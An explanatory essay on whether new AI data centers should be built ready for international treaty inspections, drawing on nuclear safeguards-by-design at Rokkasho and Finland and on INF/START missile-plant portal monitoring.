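# Designing New Data Centers for Treaty Verification

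## Data centers and what a treaty would have to check in them

An AI data center is a group of buildings filled with computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Researchers have proposed international treaties that would limit what those computers may do, for example by capping the computing used to train a new model. Checking compliance would require people or instruments inside the buildings. No such treaty is in force, but companies are already designing and building the data centers that one would cover. The question is whether they should make those buildings ready for inspection now or wait until governments have agreed on what to monitor.

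In the nuclear industry, safeguards by design means planning a facility from the start so that international inspectors can monitor it easily. Similarly, a verification-ready data center has the space, cable routes and separations that treaty monitoring would need, whether or not anyone has installed the monitoring equipment. No such data center is known to exist. The alternative is a retrofit, which adds the equipment to a data center that is already built or running.

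Verification at a data center involves three parties. The operator is the company or agency that runs the data center, the host state is the country where it stands, and the verifier is the foreign government or international body that checks compliance. The host state may well be helping the operator cheat, so the verifier cannot rely on it to enforce the treaty impartially.

### From the grid connection to the rack

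Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks the data center industry through satellite images and permits. Its guide *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, as its example. The site covers 875 acres, costs about $32 billion including equipment, and needs roughly as much electricity as Seattle.

A site like that is a campus of several buildings. In *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024) put a large cloud company's typical building at 40 to 100 megawatts. They estimate that the Microsoft building they use as an example can power 48 megawatts of computing equipment, spread over five data halls of 9.6 megawatts each. A data hall is a room of racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, and it usually has its own share of power and cooling. Each of Microsoft's halls is divided into four pods, each with its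 own generator, transformer and batteries.

Electricity typically reaches a large campus at more than 100,000 volts. A substation on the site steps it down to between 11,000 and 33,000 volts, and a transformer close to the hall lowers it to 415 volts. One branch then feeds the cooling, and the other runs through a battery system and distribution units to the racks. The batteries cover the minute or so that diesel generators need to start. Because the supply branches at known places, a verifier can meter a campus, a hall or a single pod. But the last stage is changing. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the Microsoft example, considers a move to about 800 volts of direct current inside the halls inevitable, so a meter position that suits today's racks may not suit the next ones.

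Cooling affects the building's design almost as much as power does. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a water loop, which releases it through chillers or cooling towers outdoors. This outdoor equipment is large enough to show up in satellite images, as Epoch AI points out, so a big AI data center is difficult to hide.

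Two networks connect the racks. The backend network links a cluster's AI chips to each other so that thousands of them can work on one training run. The frontend network links the cluster to users and the outside world. The backend takes a lot of cable. According to Data Center Dynamics, the fiber between servers was one reason to put them closer together when Meta redesigned its data centers for AI.

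Everything physical enters a data center through the loading docks, and failed chips leave the same way. More and more of the equipment arrives in large pieces. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Ontiveros, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 sites that use some form of prefabrication, and sometimes an entire data hall arrives by truck. An inspector at the gate might have to examine a wired room when the treaty's drafters had expected a box of chips.

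### The order of construction

Bontigui and colleagues divide a data center into site, shell and systems, which crews build in that order. Crews grade the land and pour foundations, put up the structure and roof, then install power, cooling and the data halls, and finally the servers. An operator has to settle the main electrical layout well before this work starts, because manufacturers generally build high-voltage transformers to order, with lead times of more than a year.

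Operators care intensely about time to power, the time from deciding to build a data center to having it energized and running. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a conventionally built hall takes about 16.7 months to be ready for servers, or about 13 if the power rooms are built in a factory. At a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer QTS finished the frame of a 420-megawatt phase about five months after breaking ground and delivered the building in about eleven. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. Epoch AI (2025) found that whole gigawatt campuses can take two years or less, and Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was aiming for twelve months at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

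Changing a data center's plan before the foundations are in means redoing drawings and perhaps a transformer order, but a later change can require demolishing a building. Meta began clearing land in Temple, Texas, in April 2022 and by February 2023 had built part of a data center to its older design. It had torn the structure down by April 2023, and the first two replacement buildings started operating only in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Temple*. The older design could not supply the power and cooling that AI chips need, which is a far worse defect than a missing cable duct or room. Temple is therefore good evidence that late changes can be ruinous, though it is rather weak evidence that verification would ever require a change on that scale.

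Modifying a data center once the racks are running risks a shutdown. Which changes would require one has to be inferred from the layout. Operators duplicate much of their electrical equipment so that they can service one path while the other carries the load, which should allow an electrician to install some meters without switching anything off. Moving a wall or rerouting the backend cables of a working cluster would require shutting down at least part of the hall.

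Companies add to campuses one building at a time, so later buildings can still be designed for verification even if earlier ones were not. The third building at Temple was only an outline on the ground in February 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to start operating at the end of September. Bontigui and colleagues warn, however, that the most tightly optimized prefabricated shells may leave less flexibility to change the layout later.

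### What a verifier would have to confirm

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes in detail what checking compliance would involve. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. The methods are meant to work even against a state determined to hide a violation. Operators would first declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier would then check that the declarations are true and complete, and that what they describe is within the rules.

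That breaks down into four subgoals:

- **Declared work is reported truthfully.** A given model really did come from the code and data that the operator named.
- **Declared work obeys the rules.** The models, data and code have the properties that the treaty requires, which might mean running a safety test on a model.
- **Declared clusters do no undeclared work.** All of their computing is accounted for.
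- **No undeclared clusters exist**, either inside a known data center or on a site of their own.

A building's design can help most with the third of these, and with the part of the fourth that concerns known data centers. In both cases the verifier needs to know which rooms exist, how much power they draw and which cables leave them. A hidden cluster would not need much room. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,840 Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts still use as a unit of measure, would draw about 25.9 megawatts. At that rate, a single hall in the Microsoft building could hold about 7,700 of them, enough to count as large-scale under Baker and colleagues' definition, so an operator could declare four halls out of five and break a treaty in the undeclared one.

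Design helps less with checking whether declarations are true. A verifier might sample the traffic between servers, or re-run pieces of a training run on chips that both sides trust, and a data center can be designed with room for the equipment either method needs. Design helps very little with checking whether a model obeys the rules, because that depends on the quality of the tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes AI capabilities as still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

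Inspections at declared data centers can reveal almost nothing about undeclared sites. They can show that a building's chips have not been moved elsewhere, but they cannot account for chips that never came there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. A warehouse holding the contents of one Microsoft hall would be right at that limit. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding data centers on the seabed, where it remains unclear whether frontier-scale training is feasible.

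Hidden sites put a ceiling on what better buildings can achieve. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheat will choose whichever violation is least likely to come to light, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest of the chances across the subgoals:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

Take some invented numbers. If checks inside declared buildings would catch a violation nine times in ten, and the search for hidden sites would succeed three times in ten, the whole system catches three in ten, and improving the buildings changes nothing. (The rule ignores a cheat who spreads small violations over several subgoals, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.)

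Whether hidden sites are the weak point probably depends on the size of the violation. A gigawatt campus surrounded by rows of chillers is hard to hide, so a state cheating on that scale would have good reason to do it inside a declared site, where the building's design matters. For smaller violations, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first. They also found that the eight proposed agreements they compared give more attention to monitored sites than to finding unmonitored ones. Seven call for on-site inspectors and five for tamper-proof cameras.

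Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to meet the four subgoals. Each layer could in principle suffice alone, so using several provides redundancy. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, which copy data passing along a cable, and analog sensors, which record measurements such as power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

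Of these, the taps and sensors depend most on the building. They also remove the need to trust the operator's current chips, which may not be secure enough and would be expensive to replace. Baker and colleagues estimate that four million H100s would cost $120 billion. But they say some versions of both taps and sensors could be retrofitted to existing hardware, so their framework leaves open whether the building has to be prepared in advance.

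### Diplomacy and equipment in late 2026

Governments are discussing AI oversight in general terms. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Such a framework would be much less than a treaty that limits AI development and provides for inspections of data centers.

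The United States, where many of the largest sites are located, has leaned toward voluntary measures. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump gathered top executives in September, and that they signed an agreement mainly about self-regulation. But the United States also has bilateral talks with China on AI, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has urged Washington to use them to prepare verification measures.

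Verification equipment is at the prototype stage. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies they describe did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. In March 2026, MIRI expected minimal versions of secure testing techniques to arrive soon, but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. An operator preparing a building today would be leaving room for devices whose final size and wiring are unknown.

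The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary from September 2026, describes new facilities as an opportunity to design verification in from the start and suggests voluntary pilots with government support. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues more broadly that near-term research and policy can reduce the cost and security concerns of later agreements.

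There are three positions on whether to design new data centers for treaty verification. Supporters of early design want operators to include the space, cable routes and separations that verifiers might need, because they think these cost little to include before construction and a lot to add afterward. Supporters of retrofitting think verifiers can add what they need to existing data centers. Others would not build in any access until there is a treaty, because nobody yet knows what it will require and spies might also use access built for inspectors.

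## How nuclear plants are designed for safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to confirm that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, are mostly bookkeeping. The operator declares how much uranium or plutonium came in, went out and remains. Inspectors take their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

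The IAEA defines safeguards by design as guidance to governments, designers, suppliers and buyers on taking safeguards into account when designing a plant, and calls this a voluntary best practice. Participants at a 2008 IAEA workshop wanted a more thorough approach that made safeguards a full part of the design process from first planning to decommissioning, according to *Improving the Safeguardability of Nuclear Facilities* (Bjornard, Bari and colleagues, 2009).

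Safeguards-by-design is voluntary because the IAEA's powers come from its agreements with states. Those agreements oblige a state to provide information and access but leave the design of the plant to its owner. Under the model agreement, safeguards must also avoid undue interference in a plant's operation. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design* (Bjornard, Bean and colleagues, 2010) reports that companies' main concern was that the process stay voluntary and benefit everyone involved.

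### What is compulsory

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, must declare the design of every new plant to the IAEA. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that states once had to submit a design questionnaire only six months before a plant began operating. By then engineers were probably testing the plant, so inspectors had to fit their equipment into a finished building.

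The IAEA's board moved the deadline in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a secret nuclear program in Iraq. Under the new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, a state provides preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorizes someone else to build one, and it adds detail as the design develops. (Iran says it has suspended the rule, and the IAEA denies that a state can do so on its own.)

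The European Union sets its own deadlines for declaring the design of a major plant, one 200 days before construction starts and another 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. *Safeguards by Design*, a white paper by the Finnish and Belgian nuclear regulators (STUK and FANC), finds that these deadlines are still too late to influence much of the design. Designers have usually made most of their decisions by then, and operators tend to send everything in one batch close to the deadline. An early declaration gives the IAEA the drawings but does not oblige anyone to change them.

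The other compulsory part is design information verification, in which inspectors compare the plant as built with the drawings its owner declared. In most countries it begins during excavation. Inspectors want to see rooms and pipes before radiation makes them inaccessible, to rule out a hidden production line. They have the right to repeat the check until the plant no longer counts as a nuclear facility. Operators often regard the drawings as trade secrets, so Ehinger and Johnson propose keeping the most sensitive ones at the plant, under both IAEA and state seal.

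### From concept to decommissioning

In their 2010 report, Bjornard and colleagues set out an ideal sequence based on American experience. The state's regulator passes documents between the operator and the IAEA.

| Stage | The designer and operator provide | The regulator and the IAEA provide |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The type and size of the plant, and notice that the state intends to build it | General safeguards requirements |
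| Concept | A questionnaire on location, capacity, process and materials | A proposal for what to measure and where |
| Detailed design | Drawings with room for safeguards equipment | Equipment specifications and comments on design changes |
| Construction | Access to the site and drawings of what crews actually built | Monitoring equipment, and checks of the building against the drawings |
| Operation | Regular reports on nuclear material, and notice of modifications | Inspections, from monthly to yearly depending on the plant |
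| Decommissioning | Notice of dismantling plans | Checks until the plant is decommissioned for safeguards purposes |

During the concept stage the parties also start work on a facility attachment, the document that sets out how the state's safeguards agreement applies to a particular plant. The operator usually writes the draft and the IAEA approves it. This is routine for a power reactor of a familiar type, but the attachment for a large plant of a new type may keep changing until start-up. That worries the industry because designers have to finish their drawings without knowing the final requirements.

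Bjornard and colleagues' answer is to settle a minimum early. By the end of preliminary design, the designer should know how much space the safeguards equipment needs, what mains and backup power it draws, how its data will travel, and where its cables pass through walls. (They also recommend life-cycle cost analysis to weigh such features against later inspection costs.)

### What goes into the building

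Most of the physical provisions are mundane. In *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design*, Whitlock (2025) lists wall brackets, conduits, instrument cabinets, openings for cables and places to attach seals. He describes these as minor, low-cost changes early on, but says retrofit costs are significant once the design is final. He gives no figures, and he works for the IAEA, which promotes considering safeguards early in design, but the claim is easy to believe for work such as cutting a hole through a thick concrete wall.

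Cameras need a clear line of sight. Operators sometimes block a camera's view by accident, and the IAEA then has to investigate. Hatches and container lids need a point where an inspector can attach a seal and later reach it to check it. Unattended instruments need reliable power, because inspectors can't tell whether anything moved during a gap in the record. In an earlier article in *Safeguards by Design*, Whitlock adds that designers can leave some flexibility for technology that does not exist yet.

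Some plants need specially designed instruments. Canada's CANDU reactors refuel while running, so inspectors have no refueling shutdown during which to count the fuel. Starting in the late 1970s, engineers developed monitors and counters for the standard CANDU design to track fuel from the core to the storage pool.

Designers also have to decide who owns the instruments. Bjornard and colleagues' 2009 paper gives three options: the IAEA can have its own instruments, share both the instruments and the data with the operator, or share the instruments but keep some or all of the data to itself. Sharing saves money and space, but inspectors then need to authenticate the readings, which means proving that they came from the right instrument and that nobody has altered them.

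### Rokkasho

Japan's Rokkasho plant is the best-documented attempt to plan safeguards early at a very difficult site. It is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year, which means dissolving the fuel and separating out the plutonium. A small German plant that the IAEA inspected earlier separated about 300 kilograms of plutonium a year from about 30 tonnes of fuel. At the same ratio, Rokkasho would separate about 8,000 kilograms a year. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so an error of 0.1 percent in a year's accounts could hide that much plutonium.

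Japan already had a smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai, where the IAEA had little or no say in the early design. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the first attempts to add safeguards there were either unusable or inadequate, and an improvement plan that began in 1987 lasted about ten years. Running data lines through the finished plant was nearly impossible, and an automatic sampling system would have been too intrusive and expensive to retrofit. But engineers did add instruments that tracked the liquid in the process tanks, and Ehinger and Johnson say these were of significant value despite their limitations.

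The IAEA began planning safeguards for Rokkasho in 1987. Construction started six years later and ended in 2001, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Rokkasho*. From 1988 to 1992, a forum of more than 50 specialists from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA discussed how to safeguard such a large plant. They recognized that measurements alone would not be sensitive enough to detect a diversion in time. Inspectors would also have to monitor the process continuously to confirm that the plant was operating as declared.

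As a result, Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Detectors in the unloading canals show whether spent fuel is going in or out. Inspectors have a laboratory on the site, so they don't need to ship every sample to Austria. A tracking system confirms that a sample came from the right tank and that nobody tampered with the vial.

Verifying the design was slow, and inspectors could not check every feature of the plant, so they checked the most important ones completely and a random sample of the rest. Just before workers permanently closed the process cells, the inspectors re-checked a random selection. The IAEA judged a little under 100 of the plant's hundreds of tanks to be relevant to safeguards and took part in calibrating them. Inspectors also had a laser scanner that could record a room's layout and later show whether anyone had changed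 it, although in 2010 it still needed modification before it could go back into contaminated areas.

Even with this head start, the plant needed expensive changes. According to *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010), the IAEA received preliminary design information very early but could make little use of it. The operator's contracts made design changes very difficult, and the IAEA could not yet say in detail what it needed because it had never designed safeguards for a commercial plant on this scale.

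One of the changes was to the tank where the operator makes its first accurate measurement of the dissolved fuel. Instruments blow air through tubes in the liquid and measure its level from the pressure. The Japanese had built an exact copy of the tank to test the method, but no one discovered until commissioning that sheaths around the tubes were trapping air and distorting the readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, which took a great deal of money and time.

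Shared instruments also caused problems. The forum had recommended them to save money and space, but most of those at Rokkasho were designed with little or no authentication, and adding it later raised their total cost significantly. Work on the inspectors' data system also started much too late. The operator's declarations then needed a different format and transmission method, and both changes were costly.

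Johnson and Ehinger give no sums, so we cannot tell how much money early planning saved at Rokkasho. They conclude that everyone involved should have begun serious discussions sooner. That seems right for the data system and the authentication features, which engineers knew how to build. It is less convincing for the safeguards approach as a whole, because the IAEA was still working out its methods during construction. Early advice to share instruments turned out badly enough that Johnson and Ehinger now suggest separate ones where possible.

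### Olkiluoto 3 and the Finnish repository

STUK and FANC report that late attention to safeguards at Olkiluoto 3, a large Finnish power reactor, left seals in hard-to-reach places, and that strict IT security requirements made it difficult to send data to inspectors remotely. They also describe a Belgian fuel factory that neglected safeguards while it was operating, which made it harder at the end of decommissioning to explain differences between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material.

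The two regulators say that retrofitting safeguards equipment can, in extreme cases, delay a reactor's start. They do not say this happened at Olkiluoto 3, and they give no costs for either plant. Both problems seem more like years of inconvenience than a failure of inspection.

Finland nevertheless updated its nuclear legislation in 2008, partly because of Olkiluoto 3, and in 2011 STUK began requiring preliminary design information within 60 days of parliament ratifying the decision in principle to build a plant. That is early enough for a buyer to put safeguards into the specifications it sends to bidders.

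Finland's best example of designing for safeguards early is its project for disposing of spent fuel. The company Posiva has built an encapsulation plant, which will seal the fuel into canisters, and a repository almost 500 meters underground, where the canisters will stay. Once workers fill in a tunnel, inspectors can no longer reach the fuel in it, so they have to verify all of the fuel beforehand and then watch every way in and out.

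Finnish specialists were discussing a preliminary safeguards concept by 2001. The IAEA set up a dedicated project in 2012, and Posiva applied for a construction license that December. According to STUK, the IAEA and the European Commission defined the requirements for the encapsulation plant's safeguards equipment during 2013 and 2014. Construction of the plant began in 2019, according to ENSREG, the group of European nuclear safety regulators. The designers therefore had the inspectors' requirements about five years before construction, unlike the designers of Rokkasho.

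Much of the monitoring proposed for the repository depends on its layout. *Potential SG equipment infrastructure for the Geological Repository in Finland* describes plans for surveillance and radiation monitoring at every opening into the disposal area. It also proposes checking the ventilation air for krypton-85, a gas that would escape if someone secretly reprocessed fuel underground, and using seismic sensors to detect undeclared activity. The IAEA, the European Commission and STUK must each reach their own conclusions, so the equipment must serve all three. Lam Redondo's *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories* adds a possible laser scan of each canister's weld, which would show whether anyone had opened the lid.

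Posiva still revised the encapsulation plant's design twice after applying for the license, and the plan for safeguards equipment had to change too. STUK and FANC describe these as revisions to a plan and don't mention rebuilding. *Posiva Prepares For Nuclear Systems Installation At Onkalo Encapsulation Plant* (Kraev, 2022) reports that the contractor delivered the plant's building on schedule in May 2022, as part of a disposal facility costing about €500 million. Rimppi (2025) of STUK reported that most of the safeguards equipment was in place by October 2025.

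The opening date has slipped repeatedly. Mari Lahti of Posiva once expected operations to start in about 2022, and later estimates moved to 2025 and then 2026. The government granted the operating license in October 2026, but the plant cannot start until STUK has made a final inspection. Posiva has given no start date. The long wait before the license was for STUK's safety assessment (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026), so we can learn little about safeguards from it.

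Marko Hämäläinen, who heads STUK's section for nuclear materials safeguards, says that planning for safeguards early in the design reduced the need for retrofits and saved resources for everyone. He is probably right, but he helped run the project, and there is no repository built without such early planning to compare it with. The task was also simpler than at Rokkasho, because Posiva plans to bury at most 60 sealed canisters a year, and these are much easier to account for than plutonium dissolved in a network of tanks and pipes.

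### Where the comparison with data centers weakens

The owner of a new nuclear plant in Japan or Finland knows that inspectors will come, who will send them and roughly what they will want to see. The developer of an AI data center knows none of this and has no agency to ask. Bjornard and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that project managers cannot have designers work to requirements that do not exist. Even the IAEA, with a legal mandate and almost two decades of experience inspecting reprocessing plants, struggled to state its needs at Rokkasho.

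The legal precedent is weakest in the two countries that matter most for AI. The United States and China are nuclear-weapon states, which do not have to accept inspections at every plant. They list civil plants, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. It starts verifying a plant's design information only after choosing that plant. An AI treaty with compulsory inspections would have to bind both countries more tightly than nuclear safeguards do now.

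Nuclear inspectors also have a physical material to measure. Plutonium has mass and emits radiation, and any that leaves the plant is missing from the stock. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way, but a treaty would mostly restrict how the chips are used, and the same rack can run a chatbot for customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Someone can also send a copy of a trained model out of the building over a cable, and nothing will be missing afterward.

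The continuous monitoring at Rokkasho is a closer parallel, because it checks whether a plant is doing the work its operator declared. Inspectors there can follow the element neptunium through the process and compare its path with the declared one. The work in a data center changes constantly and is far less predictable than a chemical plant's, and nobody has agreed on what inspectors should track there instead of neptunium.

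Data centers can also be built much faster than nuclear plants. The IAEA had six years to think about Rokkasho before construction began, and construction took another eight. QTS delivered its data center building in Iowa about eleven months after breaking ground. The European Union's 200 days' notice, which STUK and FANC consider too short, would be more than half of those eleven months.

A nuclear plant may also run for about 50 years, while AI racks have already outgrown the power and cooling of buildings designed only a few years ago. Designers can reasonably include a bracket for a particular camera in a spent fuel store. In a data center, the least specific provisions, such as spare floor space, reliable power and empty conduits, are the most likely to remain useful.

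## The case for designing it in: controlled entrances and separate halls

Supporters of early design want operators to settle the floor plan before the foundations go in, because doors, routes and rooms are hard to change once servers are running, while technicians can add cameras later. To know which AI chips are in a building, a verifier has to watch every opening that a chip could pass through, and the architect decides how many there are. The architect also decides whether a monitored hall shares its corridors, cooling and repair shop with halls that inspectors are not allowed to enter.

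Some of these ideas come from published proposals on AI, which call for shared monitoring of the perimeter, cameras pointed at the chips, and portals (controlled openings through which all equipment or people must pass). Some proposals also call for keeping AI chips apart from other computers. The limit on exits and the exact rules for placing cameras come from nuclear arms control. Other details, such as a repair room inside the monitored area, are extrapolated from how a data center works.

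### Guarding the gates of missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. But the Soviet Union planned to keep assembling a permitted missile, the SS-25, at its plant in Votkinsk, and the two missiles looked much alike in their canisters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history, the SS-25 had an extra stage, and its second stage was 20 centimeters longer than the SS-20's.

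The treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not go inside. The Soviet Union could therefore keep building modern missiles at its plant while American inspectors checked only what came out. A data center operator with secrets to protect might accept a similar arrangement.

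In return, the United States opened to inspectors a working rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Americans enclosed the plant's 185 acres with two miles of nine-foot double fence and built a single portal road. Any vehicle large enough to carry the longest stage of a banned missile had to leave by that road. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation reproduces, allowed at most two other exits, each with sensors, and barred aircraft from landing inside the fence except in an emergency.

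Soviet inspectors at Magna first used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether departing cargo was at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II missile, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across. Smaller loads could leave without further inspection.

The American compound at Votkinsk covered about 2.5 acres and stood 50 yards from the plant's main exit, next to the road and railway leading out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes shifts of a duty officer and three inspectors, and patrols along a 4.7-kilometer perimeter. Up to 23 of the 30 inspectors worked for a contractor, including civil engineers, linguists and chefs. Eight times a year, the team could have a missile canister opened and look inside.

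Equipping the site was slow. According to the Federation of American Scientists, crews spent thousands of hours digging conduits, pouring foundations and laying cables, and the Americans were using the first sensors by June 1989, almost a year after they arrived. The most important instrument was CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured a missile's second stage through the canister. It needed its own building, a spur rail line and a shielding wall, and the Americans finished installing it only in January 1990.

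Soviet officials then disputed that the scanner was ready. They raised concerns about X-ray safety, the storage of magnetic tapes and joint operating procedures, and on March 1 they declined to let a missile railcar through the scanner. American inspectors watched the railcar for eight days in a building on their compound. It left unscanned, although the Soviets opened the canister for the inspectors. Two more railcars followed the same day. The US secretary of state protested, and experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant. The Federation of American Scientists records that the scanner was working by the end of the month. Lifflander (2015), writing in The Moscow Times, calls the episode a rare low point. A ready-made scanner building would have saved some construction time, but the two governments would still have had to agree on how to use it.

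The later START treaty, which limited long-range weapons, also let the Americans monitor Votkinsk to count mobile missiles as they left. It did not cover Magna. Instead, the Soviet Union could monitor another Utah plant, at Promontory, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2007) still had 30 monitors at Votkinsk in March 2007. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the inspection systems of INF, START and its successor.

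This is good evidence that rival states can monitor the gates of each other's factories, but weaker evidence for designing verification in from the start, because both factories existed before the treaty. Magna's fence and portal road were in place when Soviet inspectors started work there, less than seven months after the treaty was signed.

A data center's gate would be harder to monitor, though. A missile stage does not fit through a side door, so inspectors at Magna could ignore most of the traffic, but an AI chip fits in a backpack. The verifier also has to check what goes in, since an operator might bring in undeclared chips. Because inspectors could not rule out most traffic by size, each extra door would add far more work than it did at Magna, which strengthens the case for having few of them.

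Controlled entrances let inspectors verify only which chips are inside. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect that to catch unauthorized training, inspectors would probably also need chips that log their own activity.

### MIRI's portals and cameras

The most direct proposal for data center portals comes from MIRI. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a verifier should mainly track chips, because secret data centers may be hard to find. In their low-tech version, states declare where their chips are, and inspectors visit and check a random sample against unique identifiers. The verifier then uses portals and cameras to confirm that the chips are not moved.

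Everything entering or leaving the data center, especially chips, would pass through portals that both sides monitor. Inspectors would probably also install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips, to confirm that nobody adds, removes or alters any. The cameras could also show whether anyone had changed the cabling that limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of such portals as high, meaning that they know of no major technical hurdle, and think states could have them working in less than two years. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

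Their portal proposal does not depend on new buildings, because they think data centers' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. That may be right for a site with one guarded gate and only AI chips inside, but it seems optimistic for a building with several docks and a mix of tenants.

MIRI's work supports early design more strongly for buildings that mix AI chips with other computers. A verifier can compare a data center's actual power draw with what its declared chips should use, but Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult at mixed sites. In an emergency, the parties might also want to unplug a whole data center, which would do more damage if it also ran important services unrelated to AI.

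A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It also calls for states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated chips. But according to its notes, this separation is not strictly necessary, and the inconvenience might outweigh the benefit because operators often house the two together today.

The same draft would require monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. A monitored building could then hold equipment from many owners, some of them competitors, and each would want walls between its racks and the others'.

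### From the fence to the racks

No treaty specifies what a verification-ready site should look like, so the following plan is an illustration. It starts with a fence and a single freight portal, through which all chips must enter and leave.

The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* specifies masts three or six meters high for the Soviet side's portal cameras. Cameras that measure a vehicle from the side must be at right angles to its route and no more than 50 meters away, and cameras that face the vehicle must be within 30 meters of the screening area. The monitors' building must have an unobstructed view of the portal. A designer can easily meet these conditions on an empty field, but at a finished site a row of generators may stand where a camera should go.

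The portal also has to suit the freight. Inspectors would struggle to unpack a prefabricated hall at the gate, so they would have to check it at the factory and seal it for the journey, or examine it in a yard inside the fence before crews connect it.

A single freight entrance need not delay construction much. At more than 100 kilowatts a rack, four 9.6-megawatt halls like Microsoft's hold fewer than 384 racks. If inspectors took half an hour over each rack, they would need at most 192 hours, or eight days of round-the-clock work. (The half hour is a guess, and checking all 72 chips in a rack could take much longer.)

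Staff would use a separate entrance with a bag scanner. Emergency exits are harder to control because people must always be able to push them open and leave. START's equipment list includes seals for gates, but a seal on a fire exit would have to break when someone pushes the door. Together with an alarm and a camera, the broken seal would show that the door had opened, and inspectors could then recount the chips nearby.

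The freight portal opens into a receiving room, where inspectors match each chip's identifier to the operator's declaration before the chip goes to a hall. The repair room also belongs inside the monitored area. If 2 percent of the chips in a hall of 7,700 fail each year, that is about three a week, and without a repair room inside, inspectors would have to log each failed chip out through the portal and log it, or a replacement, back in.

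Cameras in the halls, like those in a nuclear plant, need a clear line of sight. One near the ceiling at the end of an aisle could cover every rack door in the aisle if pipes and cable trays don't block its view. Inspectors should also be able to reach the seals on racks and removable panels without asking anyone to shut down a server.

START requires the two sides to agree on each portal camera's fixed field of view, and an operator would probably want the same rule indoors. The agreed view could then include the rack doors but not a technician's screen.

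### Keeping some halls closed

A hall is separable if inspectors can enter and monitor it without seeing into the next one. The walls have to run from the floor slab to the roof, because a shared space above the ceiling tiles would let someone pass equipment or cables across. Each monitored hall needs its own route from the receiving room. Pumps and valves should be in a service corridor, so that technicians can work on one hall's cooling without walking through another. Power and network connections need similar separation.

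Inspectors could then visit a hall used to train AI models while a bank's servers or a defense ministry's computers next door stay out of sight. The ministry might still object to having foreigners in the building. Baker expects concern about inspectors merely being physically near sensitive information, but points out that states accepted that risk in nuclear arms control.

However, a closed hall is also the obvious place to break the treaty, so the verifier would need some assurance about what is in it, which the portal could provide. If inspectors have watched all the freight since construction and no AI chips have gone into the closed hall, they have little reason to go in. A building that opened before monitoring began would have no such record, so someone would have to inspect its closed hall at least once.

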